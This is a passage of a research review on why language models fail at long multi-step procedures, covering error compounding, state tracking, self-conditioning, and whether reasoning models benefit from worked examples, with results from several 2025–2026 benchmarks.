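Many of the longer attempts never reached an answer. The share of outputs with a readable answer fell by about 25 percentage points as procedures grew from 5 to 95 steps. Models also wrote out fewer steps than the procedure required, and for one of the DeepSeek-distilled models, the share of these incomplete outputs rose by 46 percentage points. Of the outputs with the right number of steps, only 36.9% had every step correct.

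The prompt may have caused some of the missing steps, because it includes instructions both to show all working and to output only the final answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the most accurate model on the full benchmark at 60.0%, showed intermediate values in 15.5% of its outputs. But the prompt's wording was the same for procedures of every length, so it doesn't by itself explain why models did worse on longer ones.

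### Right answers from wrong steps

Seven of the ten models each gave a correct answer despite an incorrect step in 12% to 20% of all examples. About two in five of Ministral 14B's correct answers contained an incorrect step.

A model can get a step wrong and still reach the right answer, probably for several reasons. Some values have no effect on the answer. In one procedure that Panda and colleagues print, the model computes S6 but the last step uses only S2 and S5, so a mistake in S6 would not change the answer. Models also sometimes corrected themselves. The researchers scored the first value a model wrote for each variable, but for Nemotron 30B, the last value was right considerably more often.

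Approximation probably explains many of the other cases. The researchers accepted a value if it was within 0.1% of the correct result, or within one unit of its last written digit. Allowing 1% instead raised the share of steps completed before the first error from 51.7% to 85.1% for Magistral 24B and from 52.0% to 78.7% for Ministral. Of the ten models, these two gained the most and also had the most right answers with wrong steps. Many of their steps marked wrong were therefore close approximations, which needn't change the answer. The looser standard made almost no difference for Nemotron.

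A model can also do the steps correctly and give the wrong answer. On the procedure with the unused S6, Mistral 7B first answered 12, then worked through the steps and correctly got 8, and then repeated that the answer was 12. However, counting a problem as solved if any of a model's answers was right, instead of only if its first answer was right, made almost no difference to average accuracy.

### Is it the length or the numbers?

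Repeated multiplication and division can produce very large or very small numbers, so longer procedures could be harder simply because the arithmetic gets harder. The largest product in the benchmark exceeds 10¹⁹⁰. Models were about 35 percentage points more accurate on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division.

Panda and colleagues tested whether extreme values explain the decline by looking only at procedures in which every value stayed below 100. Accuracy still fell, from 59.6% on procedures of 5 to 15 steps to 33.6% on those of 85 to 95 steps. Removing procedures with infinite or undefined values changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point. Extreme values therefore explain only some of the decline. The first check is imperfect because it limits only the largest value. The remaining procedures may still involve awkward fractions, and the long ones probably contain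 a different mix of operations from the short ones.

The choice of models is a bigger limitation. The ten models behind the step-level results have at most 30 billion weights. Panda and colleagues kept the working of the two largest models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5, for only some of the simpler procedures. On the procedures available for every model, which had small inputs and look-back 1, DeepSeek-V3.2 got every step right in 99.3% of cases and Kimi-K2.5 in 97.5%. But their first-answer accuracy across the full benchmark was only about 56%, and without the rest of their working, we can't tell whether they failed in the same way as the smaller models.

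They also tested no commercial frontier models. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) partly fills that gap with a related task, predicting the output of a program. The researchers gave o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 427 short Python programs, with 12 inputs each. Accuracy ranged from 85% to 98%, depending on the model and the type of input. For each failure on a valid input, the researchers found the first statement where the model's reasoning differed from the program's actual execution.

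About half of these failures began at basic statements such as assignments and arithmetic, not at loops or conditions. Nearly half were computation errors, which include miscounting. Gemini, for example, counted a list of 50 a's and 50 b's as 48 and 48. It also traced another program correctly to "aaayyyaba" and then reported "aaayyyaab". Many of the failures came from inputs designed to be extreme, so ordinary programs would probably produce fewer computation errors. Still, the results agree with Panda and colleagues' finding that when reasoning models fail, they commonly do so at simple calculations.

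### Losing track of the state

Tracking errors are easier to see in tasks with little or no arithmetic. In one task from *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), twelve models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, had to reorder a list by swapping neighbouring elements. In one example, the list is [1, 3, 4, 2, 5] and the model's next move is to swap the second and third elements. This should give [1, 4, 3, 2, 5], but the model writes [1, 4, 2, 3, 5]. It then applies the next swap correctly to the wrong list, which Dziri and colleagues would call a propagation error.

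Guo and colleagues classified 2,847 failed attempts from eight kinds of task. The table gives percentages. Depth is the smallest number of operations that solves the problem.

| Type of failure | All depths | Depth 10 or less | Depth over 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State transposition: an element ends up in the wrong position | 35 | 42 | 31 |
| Operator misapplication: the right operation, carried out wrongly | 27 | 31 | 24 |
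| Premature termination: the model declares success too soon | 21 | 18 | 23 |
| Circular reasoning: the model returns to earlier states | 11 | 5 | 14 |
| Hallucination: the model writes a state that can't exist | 6 | 4 | 8 |

The boundary between the first two categories isn't clear. The mistaken swap counts as a transposition, but it is also the right operation carried out wrongly. Together, the two categories cover 62% of the failures, so most failures involved a mistake in executing an operation.

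The models went in circles and stopped too soon more often at greater depths. This may be partly because they had to find a solution by choosing the swaps themselves, whereas Panda and colleagues' prompts stated every step. An early error may also lead to later ones, since Guo and colleagues found that errors were more likely right after another error.

The percentages don't show how common each failure is in ordinary use, because Guo and colleagues sampled equally from each range of depths where they could and left out attempts that didn't follow the required format. When much of a model's reasoning is hidden, as with o3, the first visible mistake may not be the first one the model made.

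*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) isolated tracking more fully by having gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, an algorithm that turns a text into a 32-character code. Separate programs did all the arithmetic, so the model only had to make 196 calls to them in the right order and carry four numbers from one round to the next. With one provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a code got it right, but another 71 runs never produced one.

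The four numbers have to change places after each round, and the most common new error was putting them in the wrong order, much like the misplaced elements in Guo and colleagues' lists. When Pai and Xian replaced the programs with a second copy of the model, using majority votes to reduce arithmetic mistakes, most failures still came from tracking. The sample is small and covers a single model. But because the arithmetic was either exact or checked separately, the experiment shows that tracking can fail even when every calculation is right.

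*Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found a similar pattern in models trained to carry out a search step by step. The models almost never chose the wrong place to search next. Steps where they had to record whether a result was new or a duplicate made up 57% of the opportunities for error but 92% of the first errors.

Some tracking errors also recur in the same place. Seven of Pai and Xian's long runs skipped rounds 40 to 47, and none of the successful runs did. MD5's 64 rounds come in four blocks of 16, and the skipped rounds are the second half of the third block. A couple of runs also skipped the second half of the second block. These omissions are too regular to be random copying mistakes, and Pai and Xian suggest that the model was ending a repetitive block early.

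## Why does accuracy fall as procedures get longer?

Accuracy falls mainly because every extra step is another chance to make a mistake, and one mistake usually makes the final answer wrong. Many models also get worse at the individual steps as a procedure goes on. Their own earlier mistakes, the increasing length of the text and shorter reasoning on each part can all contribute. Only weak evidence supports some researchers' claim that chains of reasoning have an intrinsic length limit.

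### How small error rates compound

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent. It then completes t steps without a mistake with probability pᵗ. The horizon length, the number of steps at which task accuracy drops below a set level, follows from this. For a level of 50%, it is

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Step accuracy | Horizon at 50% task accuracy | Horizon at 95% task accuracy |
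|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | less than 1 step |
| 99% | 69 steps | 5 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 51 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 513 steps |

The usual 50% accuracy level is a low standard for measuring a model's horizon. A model with 99% step accuracy has a horizon of 69 steps at that level, but only about five steps if the final answer must be right 95% of the time.

When errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step can carry out procedures ten times as long. Yet it looks hardly any better on a test of single steps, which is the "illusion" in the title of the paper by Sinha and colleagues.

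To solve a 14-step PEN chain half the time, a model needs about 95% accuracy on each step, far more than GPT-4 achieved without code. A solver that takes no notes needs three operations per step (left, match and right), or 42 for the whole chain. If it did each operation correctly 98% of the time, it would solve only about 43% of such chains.

The formula assumes that p stays the same throughout and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues use it only as an illustration. They note that the AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in slides for a 2023 debate, one of which had the title "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, each based on the text so far.)

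A constant error rate fits some data well. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) examined one kind of carrying mistake in long additions. For some models, the pattern of mistakes matched an equal and independent chance of error at each place where the mistake could occur.

Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, fitted the formula to five models on procedures of 5 to 50 steps. They report that the formula explains more than 90% of the variation in accuracy on two of their three tasks. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to update seven variables, its fitted accuracy per step was 98.7%. That predicts 52% accuracy on the whole task at 50 steps, and Claude got 55%.

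The fit was much worse when Claude had to rotate and shift a small grid of numbers. The fitted rate of 92.9% per step predicts 48% accuracy at ten steps and 2.5% at 50, but Claude got 25% and 10%. Some of its successes on long procedures were lucky, since 21% of its correct grid answers came after a wrong step.

In the third task, each step added an alliance or rivalry between two of ten agents, and the model had to update every relationship that followed from it. Claude's fitted step accuracy was 86.3%, which gives a horizon of 4.7 steps. But a single step can involve many small updates, so this horizon isn't directly comparable with those for the other tasks.

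For a given average accuracy per step, more runs finish without a mistake when errors cluster in the same runs, because extra errors in a run that is already wrong don't lower task accuracy. If two steps each have an average accuracy of 90%, 81% of runs have no mistake when errors are independent, compared with 90% when the errors always occur together. Chapra and colleagues warn that the formula is too optimistic because one error makes later errors more likely, but that reasoning is mistaken for task accuracy.

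The formula also can't be tested on an average over many different models. Panda and colleagues found that average accuracy fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95. A single constant error rate per step would produce a much faster decline. The observed decline was probably slower because the strongest models still succeeded on procedures much longer than those the weakest failed on.

### Testing execution without planning

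Compounding explains why a small error rate matters, but not where the errors come from. To find their source, Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately from planning. They believe the models in the Tower of Hanoi dispute failed at execution, because the models followed a correct plan for many moves before going wrong.

Their own experiment gives the model both the plan and the knowledge it needs. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99, and a few solved examples. At each turn, the model receives one word and has to reply with the running total. If the first three words are "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31) and "doubt" (−64), the correct replies are 88, 57 and −7.

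The researchers first tested two open model families, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, without letting them write out intermediate steps. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. Falling to 50% at turn 15 corresponds to a constant accuracy of about 95% per step.

Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task requires no knowledge beyond the dictionary. Some failures occurred because a model broke the answer format. Qwen3-8B, for example, sometimes wrote out the whole addition when only the total was allowed. But the researchers found that formatting mistakes were not the main source of error.

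The individual operations don't explain the decline either, since models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up a word or only had to add two given numbers. Accuracy declined slowly when they received the numbers directly and kept a running total, and faster when they also had to look up each number. The difficulty seems to be keeping track of the total while doing something else.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

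Step accuracy on the running sum fell as the conversation went on. Inherited errors can't explain this, since step accuracy excludes them.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy fell because the conversation was getting longer or because the models were reacting to their own mistakes. They replaced the models' earlier replies with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

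With an error-free history, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone had some effect. The largest models tested, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect. As the share of errors in the history rose, accuracy fell for models of every size. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning.

Self-conditioning may come from the same ability that makes few-shot prompting work. A model tends to continue the pattern in its context, and its earlier replies act somewhat like extra examples. If many of them are wrong, the model may continue the pattern with another wrong answer.

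Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not self-condition, even when every earlier reply was wrong. Chain-of-thought prompting did not protect the Gemma 3 models in the same way. Reinforcement learning may have shifted the Qwen3 models away from continuing a pattern and toward producing the right answer. But their reasoning also didn't refer to their earlier answers, so they may have just ignored the wrong totals. Hiding older turns from a model without reasoning also helped, which fits the second explanation.

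Failed attempts in the prompt can make even reasoning models less accurate. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems and failed attempts at them, and asked the models to check each attempt before writing their own solution. On four sets of competition mathematics problems, one failed attempt lowered the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b by 27 to 38 points and that of Qwen3-32B by 4 to 24. GPT-5 lost at most about 6 points and Gemini 3 Pro at most 4. Telling models that the attempt was wrong did not remove the effect.

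The two experiments are not directly comparable, because this one used failed solutions to whole problems and the other used wrong values in a chain. Still, Qwen3-32B was vulnerable here, while its model family resisted wrong totals in the other experiment, so resistance to earlier errors depends on the task.

The link also appears outside controlled experiments, but it is harder to interpret there. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that when 15% of the earlier items in a long answer were wrong, only about half of the later ones were right. But a model that knows little about a topic will make mistakes throughout, even if the early ones don't cause the later ones. Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failures by AI agents and judged that 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning, though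 they acknowledge that such judgements are subjective.

### How far reasoning models get

Sinha and colleagues then gave models many words at once and asked for the sum in a single reply. Without written working, none of the large non-reasoning models could handle more than six words. With reasoning, models reached at least 80% accuracy on far longer lists. The last column shows the average error rate implied by each maximum length, using the compounding formula.

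| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 1 in about 9,800 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 words | 1 in about 1,900 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | 1 in about 1,700 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 1 in about 540 steps |

These figures date from 2025, and nobody appears to have published the same measurement for the frontier models of late 2026.

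They also probably overstate how long a chain the models could follow. Numbers can be added in any order, so a model can add them in groups and combine the results. In principle, a transformer could even add the numbers in parallel. A PEN chain has no such shortcut, because each match determines where to look next.

Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a task that is harder to do in parallel, multiplying a series of 2 × 2 matrices. No model could multiply even two matrices without written working, and reasoning again helped substantially. But each matrix step involves several lookups, multiplications and additions, so the lengths from the two tasks can't be compared directly.

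The earlier test, with one word per turn, doesn't have this weakness, because the model has to give each total before it sees the next word. The number of steps alone doesn't determine how hard a procedure is, since the way they are divided into turns also matters. For the same total number of additions, Qwen3-32B did worse with many short turns than with fewer long ones, while Gemma 3 12B did best with either the most turns or the fewest.

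### What more text does

"Longer context" covers several changes. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, separated some of them by giving Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to update a running count of records, rewrite a code in capitals and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead.

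In 8,000 steps over 20 runs, the model never got the count wrong. Its error rate for the codes and sums stayed fairly steady, at about 0.4% to 0.5% per step. But its rate of first errors in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

The increase in errors came partly from records that had last appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier, which could only occur late in a run. Records that had last appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier did not become harder to recognise. The model also reported new codes as duplicates once in the first half of the runs and 39 times in the second half. The longer history therefore mainly reduced accuracy on the operation that required searching it.

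When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each new record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, while the codes and sums were barely affected. The total amount of text can't explain the errors. The block made the prompt only about 14% longer at step 100, and without it the count stayed correct even as the prompt grew well beyond that length by the end of each run. A list of codes the model had already seen also disrupted the count, even though the list was relevant to the task.

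Serval also changed one value in the model's own history, making the count too high by 10. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. Each later count was one more than the last, so the model made no further mistakes by step accuracy, even though every count after the change was wrong by task accuracy. When a reminder of the true count came before each later message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps.

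A single wrong value can make the final answer wrong without making any later step harder. This differs from self-conditioning, in which earlier errors make the model worse at the next step.

The ledger results come from one small model without reasoning, and Serval calls the count trivial because a model can maintain it by continuing an obvious pattern. The results still agree with *LEAD* (2026), which found that isolating steps improved reliability more than shortening the context did.

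### Less reasoning on each part

A model may also produce less reasoning about each part of a prompt when there are more parts. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* measured this by giving open reasoning models several unrelated questions at once. With k questions in the prompt, the reasoning on each question shrank to roughly k^−0.54 times its length when asked alone. So with ten questions, each got about 29% as much reasoning, although the total was still about 2.9 times that for a single question.

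The exponent of −0.54 is a median over models and datasets. Individual exponents ranged from −0.88 to −0.04, so with ten questions, a model could do anywhere from 13% to 91% of its usual reasoning on each.

The researchers call this implicit budgeting, because the prompt set no limit and most responses used less than a quarter of the available context. Reasoning shortened by about the same proportion on all questions, but accuracy fell most on those that normally needed long reasoning. Forcing the reasoning to stop early produced the same pattern, which suggests that shorter reasoning at least partly caused the errors.

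Claude Opus 5, which lost about 7 points with ten questions, probably shortens its reasoning less than the typical open model. In random batches of six from the full question set, its output per question fell by 18%, while the median exponent would predict a 62% reduction in reasoning. Its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points in these batches.

A 7-point loss would be far more damaging in a composed procedure, where later steps depend on earlier ones. If accuracy on each of ten chained steps fell from 100% to 93%, the model would complete the whole chain correctly only 48% of the time.

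But the loss per step may well be smaller, because matching two letters or adding two digits takes very little reasoning, and combining questions did not lower accuracy on the two datasets whose questions needed the least. Budgeting is more likely to matter when steps are long, or when a model shortens its work by leaving steps out. Panda and colleagues' models left out steps in longer procedures, and gpt-oss-120b skipped whole blocks of rounds when computing MD5. Neither experiment established that a reasoning budget was the cause, and the fragility study did not test dependent tasks.

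### Weighing the explanations

The explanations differ in what they predict for step accuracy, and in whether they can account for the first mistake in a run.

| Explanation | What happens to step accuracy | Can it cause the first mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Compounding | It stays the same | Yes |
| Self-conditioning | It falls after a mistake | No |
| Longer context | It can fall even without mistakes | Yes |
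| Implicit budgeting | It falls when a step needs more reasoning than it gets | Yes |

The last column matters because one mistake usually makes the final answer wrong. Self-conditioning begins only after a mistake, so it adds little to the decline in task accuracy when the model can't recover. It matters more when the model could still correct itself or when a partly correct result has some value. Self-conditioning also makes average step accuracy a misleading guide to task accuracy, since a few runs may contain most of the mistakes.

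Compounding is the most important explanation for lower task accuracy. Context length and budgeting may raise the error rate. An error-free history of 100 turns reduced accuracy in small models but made almost no difference in the largest ones, at least on a running sum. Budgeting is a plausible problem for current reasoning models, but nobody has yet measured its effect on a chained procedure.

Researchers could separate these causes by recording, for each step, whether any earlier value was wrong, how far back the necessary information was, and how much reasoning the model wrote. Comparing short and long procedures alone can't separate them, because all three change at once.

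### Is there an intrinsic limit?

Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, argues that no model can extend a single chain of reasoning indefinitely, even when the task involves no search. The argument concerns what Liao calls decision advantage, the probability a model gives to the correct conclusion minus the probability it gives to the opposite. If every step multiplies the available information by at most a factor η, where η is less than 1, the advantage shrinks exponentially. It falls below a chosen threshold τ after at most

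L* = ln(ρ₀/τ) / (−ln η)

steps, where ρ₀ is the initial advantage. With ρ₀ = 1, τ = 0.5 and η = 0.99, the limit is 69 steps. This is the compounding formula again, with η in place of p.

The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that information shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at every step, which Liao says is "not derived here". The theorem also excludes backtracking and any outside information that could restore what was lost. But a reasoning model can check and revise its work, and writing down an intermediate value can prevent gradual loss. Once a model has correctly written "57", the next step can start from exactly 57, however uncertain the model was before.

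The theorem gives no value of η for any actual model either. If η is extremely close to 1, the limit exists but does not matter in practice. Serval's model kept a correct count through 400 steps in every undisturbed run, so any loss of information on that simple task must have been very small.

Liao's experiments don't settle the question. The test on chains without branches is a simulation in which Liao added the noise by hand. The only language models tested, Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o, explored rooms in a text-based game. Periodic resets helped them visit more rooms and go in circles less often, but the game doesn't measure how long a model can carry out a fixed procedure.

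Guo and colleagues offer better evidence for a limit. The twelve models they tested dropped below 50% accuracy on list-reordering puzzles at depths of 19 to 31 swaps. The depth was 22 for GPT-4o, 27 for Claude Opus 4.5, 29 for DeepSeek-R1 and 31 for o3-mini. For GPT-4o, a growing error rate fitted the results significantly better than a constant one. The fitted error rate starts at about 2% per step and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each further step. If it stayed at 2%, accuracy would drop below 50% at about 35 steps instead of 22.

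They attribute the increase in errors to attention, which they argue becomes less focused as the chain grows. In the five open models they examined, attention did spread out as accuracy fell. But both also change with depth, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. They calculate that the measured spread accounts for only about 11% of the increase in errors that their model requires.

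The puzzles also require planning as well as execution. Longer solutions are harder to find, and this alone could make the error rate appear to grow with depth. Two further tests provide limited support for an architectural limit. Cutting one model's context window from 128,000 tokens to 8,000 left its horizon unchanged, but both windows were far larger than the reasoning required. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 solutions of optimal length raised its accuracy by only 0.9 points, but the researchers trained no other model this way. They also ran the reasoning models at medium effort and describe the resulting horizons as lower bounds.

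How many steps a single model can complete accurately depends heavily on what the steps require. DeepSeek-R1 could add more than 100 numbers in a running sum with at least 80% accuracy, but its accuracy fell below 50% at 29 swaps. The running-sum result is hard to reconcile with a universal limit of around 30 steps.

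## Do models trained to reason still need worked examples?

Models that write out their own reasoning rarely need worked examples for tasks they already know, such as school mathematics, and examples have sometimes made them less accurate. They can learn a new procedure only from the prompt, where a clear description may work as well as an example. However, frontier models from 2025 and early 2026 often failed at new procedures even when the prompt stated all the rules.

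### Examples in familiar mathematics

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether worked examples still help models solve mathematics problems. It used 1,319 school word problems from GSM8K and 5,000 harder competition problems from MATH. The main models were open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families, with up to 72 billion parameters. Every prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the study compared results with and without examples.

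On GSM8K, the apparent benefit of examples was mostly an artefact of the scoring. The prompt told models to put the final answer in a box, but the standard scoring program took the last number in the response. When the researchers changed the program to take the answer from the box, prompts without examples did best. The examples had mainly taught the models to format their answers for the original program. Under the old scoring, examples still helped somewhat when the researchers blanked out everything in them except the phrase "So the answer is".

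Using the corrected scoring, the researchers tested seven ways of choosing eight examples, including choosing at random and choosing those with the most steps. Most of these methods did no better than a prompt without examples. Changing the number of examples raised accuracy by about 0.2 points at best, and on MATH nearly every set of examples lowered accuracy.

Some older or smaller models, such as Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, still gained significantly from examples, so these results don't conflict with those Wei and colleagues reported in 2022. A model that can't yet produce good steps on its own has more to learn from seeing them in examples.

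Cheng, Pan and colleagues also tried longer solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max as examples. These worked better than ordinary examples but seldom beat using no examples. Replacing half of the text in the examples with "XXX" usually did little harm, and Qwen2.5-72B sometimes did slightly better with the damaged examples.

On GSM8K, adding eight examples turned 92 of Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers into right ones and 91 of its right answers into wrong ones. The examples clearly affected the model's answers, even though they didn't make it better at mathematics, so the conclusion that strong models tend to ignore the examples goes a little too far.

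### Examples of an unfamiliar way of reasoning

Examples are more useful when a model has to reason in a way it normally wouldn't. In *EffiReason-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary chain-of-thought prompting with three methods meant to shorten the reasoning. Skeleton-of-Thought has the model write an outline and then fill it in. Chain-of-Draft allows only a few words per step, and Sketch-of-Thought uses compressed templates.

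Without examples, the outline method lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 75.0% to 46.2% on 500 MATH problems and from 90.6% to 70.1% on GSM8K. Further tests used prompts with 1, 4, 8 or 12 worked examples, drafted by GPT-4o and checked by people. The outline method improved with more examples and came close to ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on both sets, while Chain-of-Draft and Sketch-of-Thought hardly improved on GSM8K.

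Examples of logic puzzles also made the outline method more accurate on mathematics. They can't have taught the model much mathematics, so they probably taught it how to use an outline.

Huang and colleagues then damaged the examples by deleting, repeating or reordering steps, or by slightly changing numbers and connecting words. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting lost the least accuracy, while the two compressed methods lost the most, especially on mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B already had a method for solving these problems and could use it when an example was wrong. Codex seems to have depended much more on its addition examples in 2022, when consistent mistakes in them ruined its accuracy.

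### Tests on reasoning models

None of these experiments tested a reasoning model, though people sometimes cite the first study as if it did. For example, tianpan.co's *Prompting Reasoning Models Differently* (2026), a guide for developers, cites it as if Qwen2.5 were a reasoning model. The guide also reports that DeepSeek found that worked examples made its reasoning models perform worse, and that DeepSeek evaluates those models without any.

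*Absurd World* (2026), which tests models on altered versions of real-world rules, found a similar result for DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of R1. The model got everything right without examples, but with them its accuracy was between 88% and 98%, depending on the rules. The loss was modest, and several models without built-in reasoning lost much more. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, fell from 89% to 67% on one set of rules.

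Examples also made o1-preview worse at medical questions, according to PromptHub's *Prompt engineering with reasoning models*. Yet o1-preview gained 15 points on PEN when the prompt added phased examples to a description. The likely reason for the difference is that the model already had a good method for answering medical questions, whereas the PEN examples gave it a better method than its own.

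The benefit of examples can depend more on the task than on the type of model. In *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy on one task was 89.1% with examples and 5.5% without. Such a large drop suggests that the rest of the prompt left out something essential, perhaps only the answer format. Reasoning models were generally less affected by the lack of examples, but they also lost accuracy on some tasks.

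A similar pattern holds outside mathematics. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested inferences from general statements that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". Examples raised Claude 3 Haiku's score by about 25% but made little difference to most models already good at the task. Claude 3 Opus's score fell by about 7%.

### What developers recommend

OpenAI advises trying its reasoning models without examples first, then adding some if the first attempt isn't good enough. Its guidance for the o-series, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, says that these models "often don't need few-shot examples to produce good results". The Decoder's *Boomer prompts don't work with its new reasoning models, OpenAI says* also reports the advice to start without examples, along with a recommendation not to tell these models to "think step by step", since they do so anyway.

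Anthropic is more favourable to examples. Its *Prompting best practices*, as of September 2026, calls them one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure, and says they also improve accuracy. A June 2026 version went further, recommending three to five examples and saying they could "dramatically" improve accuracy.

Anthropic's *Extended thinking tips* (2025), which covers models that reason before answering, says that Claude will follow the pattern of reasoning shown in an example but may do better with "free rein". This suggests that examples can hurt by leading a model to imitate a worse method than it would have used on its own.

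The two companies disagree less than it may seem, because both allow for examples when the output has to meet particular requirements. This fits what Cheng, Pan and colleagues found about format. Neither guide gives experimental results to support its advice, and neither deals specifically with teaching a model a long, invented procedure.

### When the prompt is the only source

School mathematics is a poor test of whether a model can learn from examples, because training has already taught a strong model procedures such as adding fractions, so a worked example adds almost nothing. Cheng, Pan and colleagues make this point themselves, comparing strong models to experts who no longer need worked examples.

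A model has no prior knowledge of an invented procedure. If a made-up game lets a piece move only after its neighbour has moved, for example, the prompt has to convey this rule somehow.

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested learning of this kind. Experts wrote or assembled 500 sets of material that models were unlikely to have seen in training, such as the laws of a fictional country, the rules of a new game and the manual for an invented drone system. They wrote 1,899 tasks based on this material. When tested without the material, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

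The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of ten models solved in its reasoning mode. "Rule systems" covers systems such as games and programming languages, "procedures" covers manuals and workflows, and "discovery" covers experimental data, observations and simulated environments. The overall score also includes a fourth category, specialist knowledge.

| Model | Overall | Rule systems | Procedures | Discovery |
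|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 23.8 | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1 | 19.0 | 22.6 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1 | 17.2 | 21.4 | 11.7 |
| o3 | 17.8 | 17.6 | 19.5 | 13.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 17.6 | 17.0 | 18.8 | 12.6 |
| HY 2.0 | 17.2 | 17.3 | 19.4 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8 | 17.7 | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Qwen 3 Max | 14.1 | 15.6 | 15.2 | 9.0 |
| Doubao 1.6 | 13.4 | 14.2 | 13.9 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2 | 13.8 | 14.2 | 8.0 |

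These scores are from February 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since.

The scoring is also very strict, because an answer counts only if it meets every criterion, and tasks have 16.6 criteria on average. If the criteria were independent, a model that met 92% of them would solve only about a quarter of the tasks, which is close to GPT-5.1's score. So the low scores don't mean the models learned little from the material.

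More reasoning helped only slightly. GPT-5.1 solved 21.2% of the tasks at low reasoning effort and 23.7% at high effort.

### Inferring a rule or applying it

The material for the rule-system and procedure tasks states the rules, so the model mainly has to apply them. The discovery tasks often require it to find a pattern first. The ten models averaged about 12% on discovery, roughly six points below the other categories, and Dou and colleagues conclude that inferring rules is harder than applying them.

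The more detailed results make this doubtful. When the models had to work out a law from experimental measurements, GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 26.9%, both better than their results on the procedures. Tasks based on observations and simulated environments lowered the average, and a simulation tests much more than the ability to infer a rule. The discovery inputs were also about twice as long as those for procedures, and accuracy generally fell with length.

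The models had serious difficulty applying stated rules. Among GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55% ignored something in the material, 62% used something incorrectly and 35% broke a formatting requirement (an answer could do more than one). Stronger models tended to ignore less of the material, but all ten models used something incorrectly in at least 60% of their failed answers.

In one task, a user asks for a command that would bypass a drone's safety checks so it can make an urgent delivery of hazardous goods. Gemini 3 Pro correctly identified that the manual contains no such command and refused, but the safe alternative it wrote omitted the required airspace request and did not fill in the drone's number or destination.

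### Unfamiliar programming languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) compared prompts containing a programming language's full documentation with prompts that also included three solved programs. It set 80 programming problems in five languages that almost nobody uses. One, Brainfuck, has eight commands, which do little more than move along a row of cells and change the numbers in them. Another, Whitespace, is written entirely in spaces, tabs and line breaks.

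The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the unfamiliar languages, their highest score without feedback was 8.8%, by GPT-5.4 with three examples in Befunge-98, a language laid out on a grid. It scored 2.5% with documentation alone. But Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 5.0% to 3.8% in the same language with the examples, and the overall gain from adding examples was negligible. Sharma and Chopra report a gain of 0.8 points, though the scores in their table average to a gain of about 0.3.

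The three solved programs show what correct code looks like, but not how to get from a problem to a program. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether examples with the reasoning written out would have helped more.

Examples may also work better when a language resembles one the model knows. Sharma and Chopra cite an earlier study in which examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8% in Pyth, a language derived from Python.

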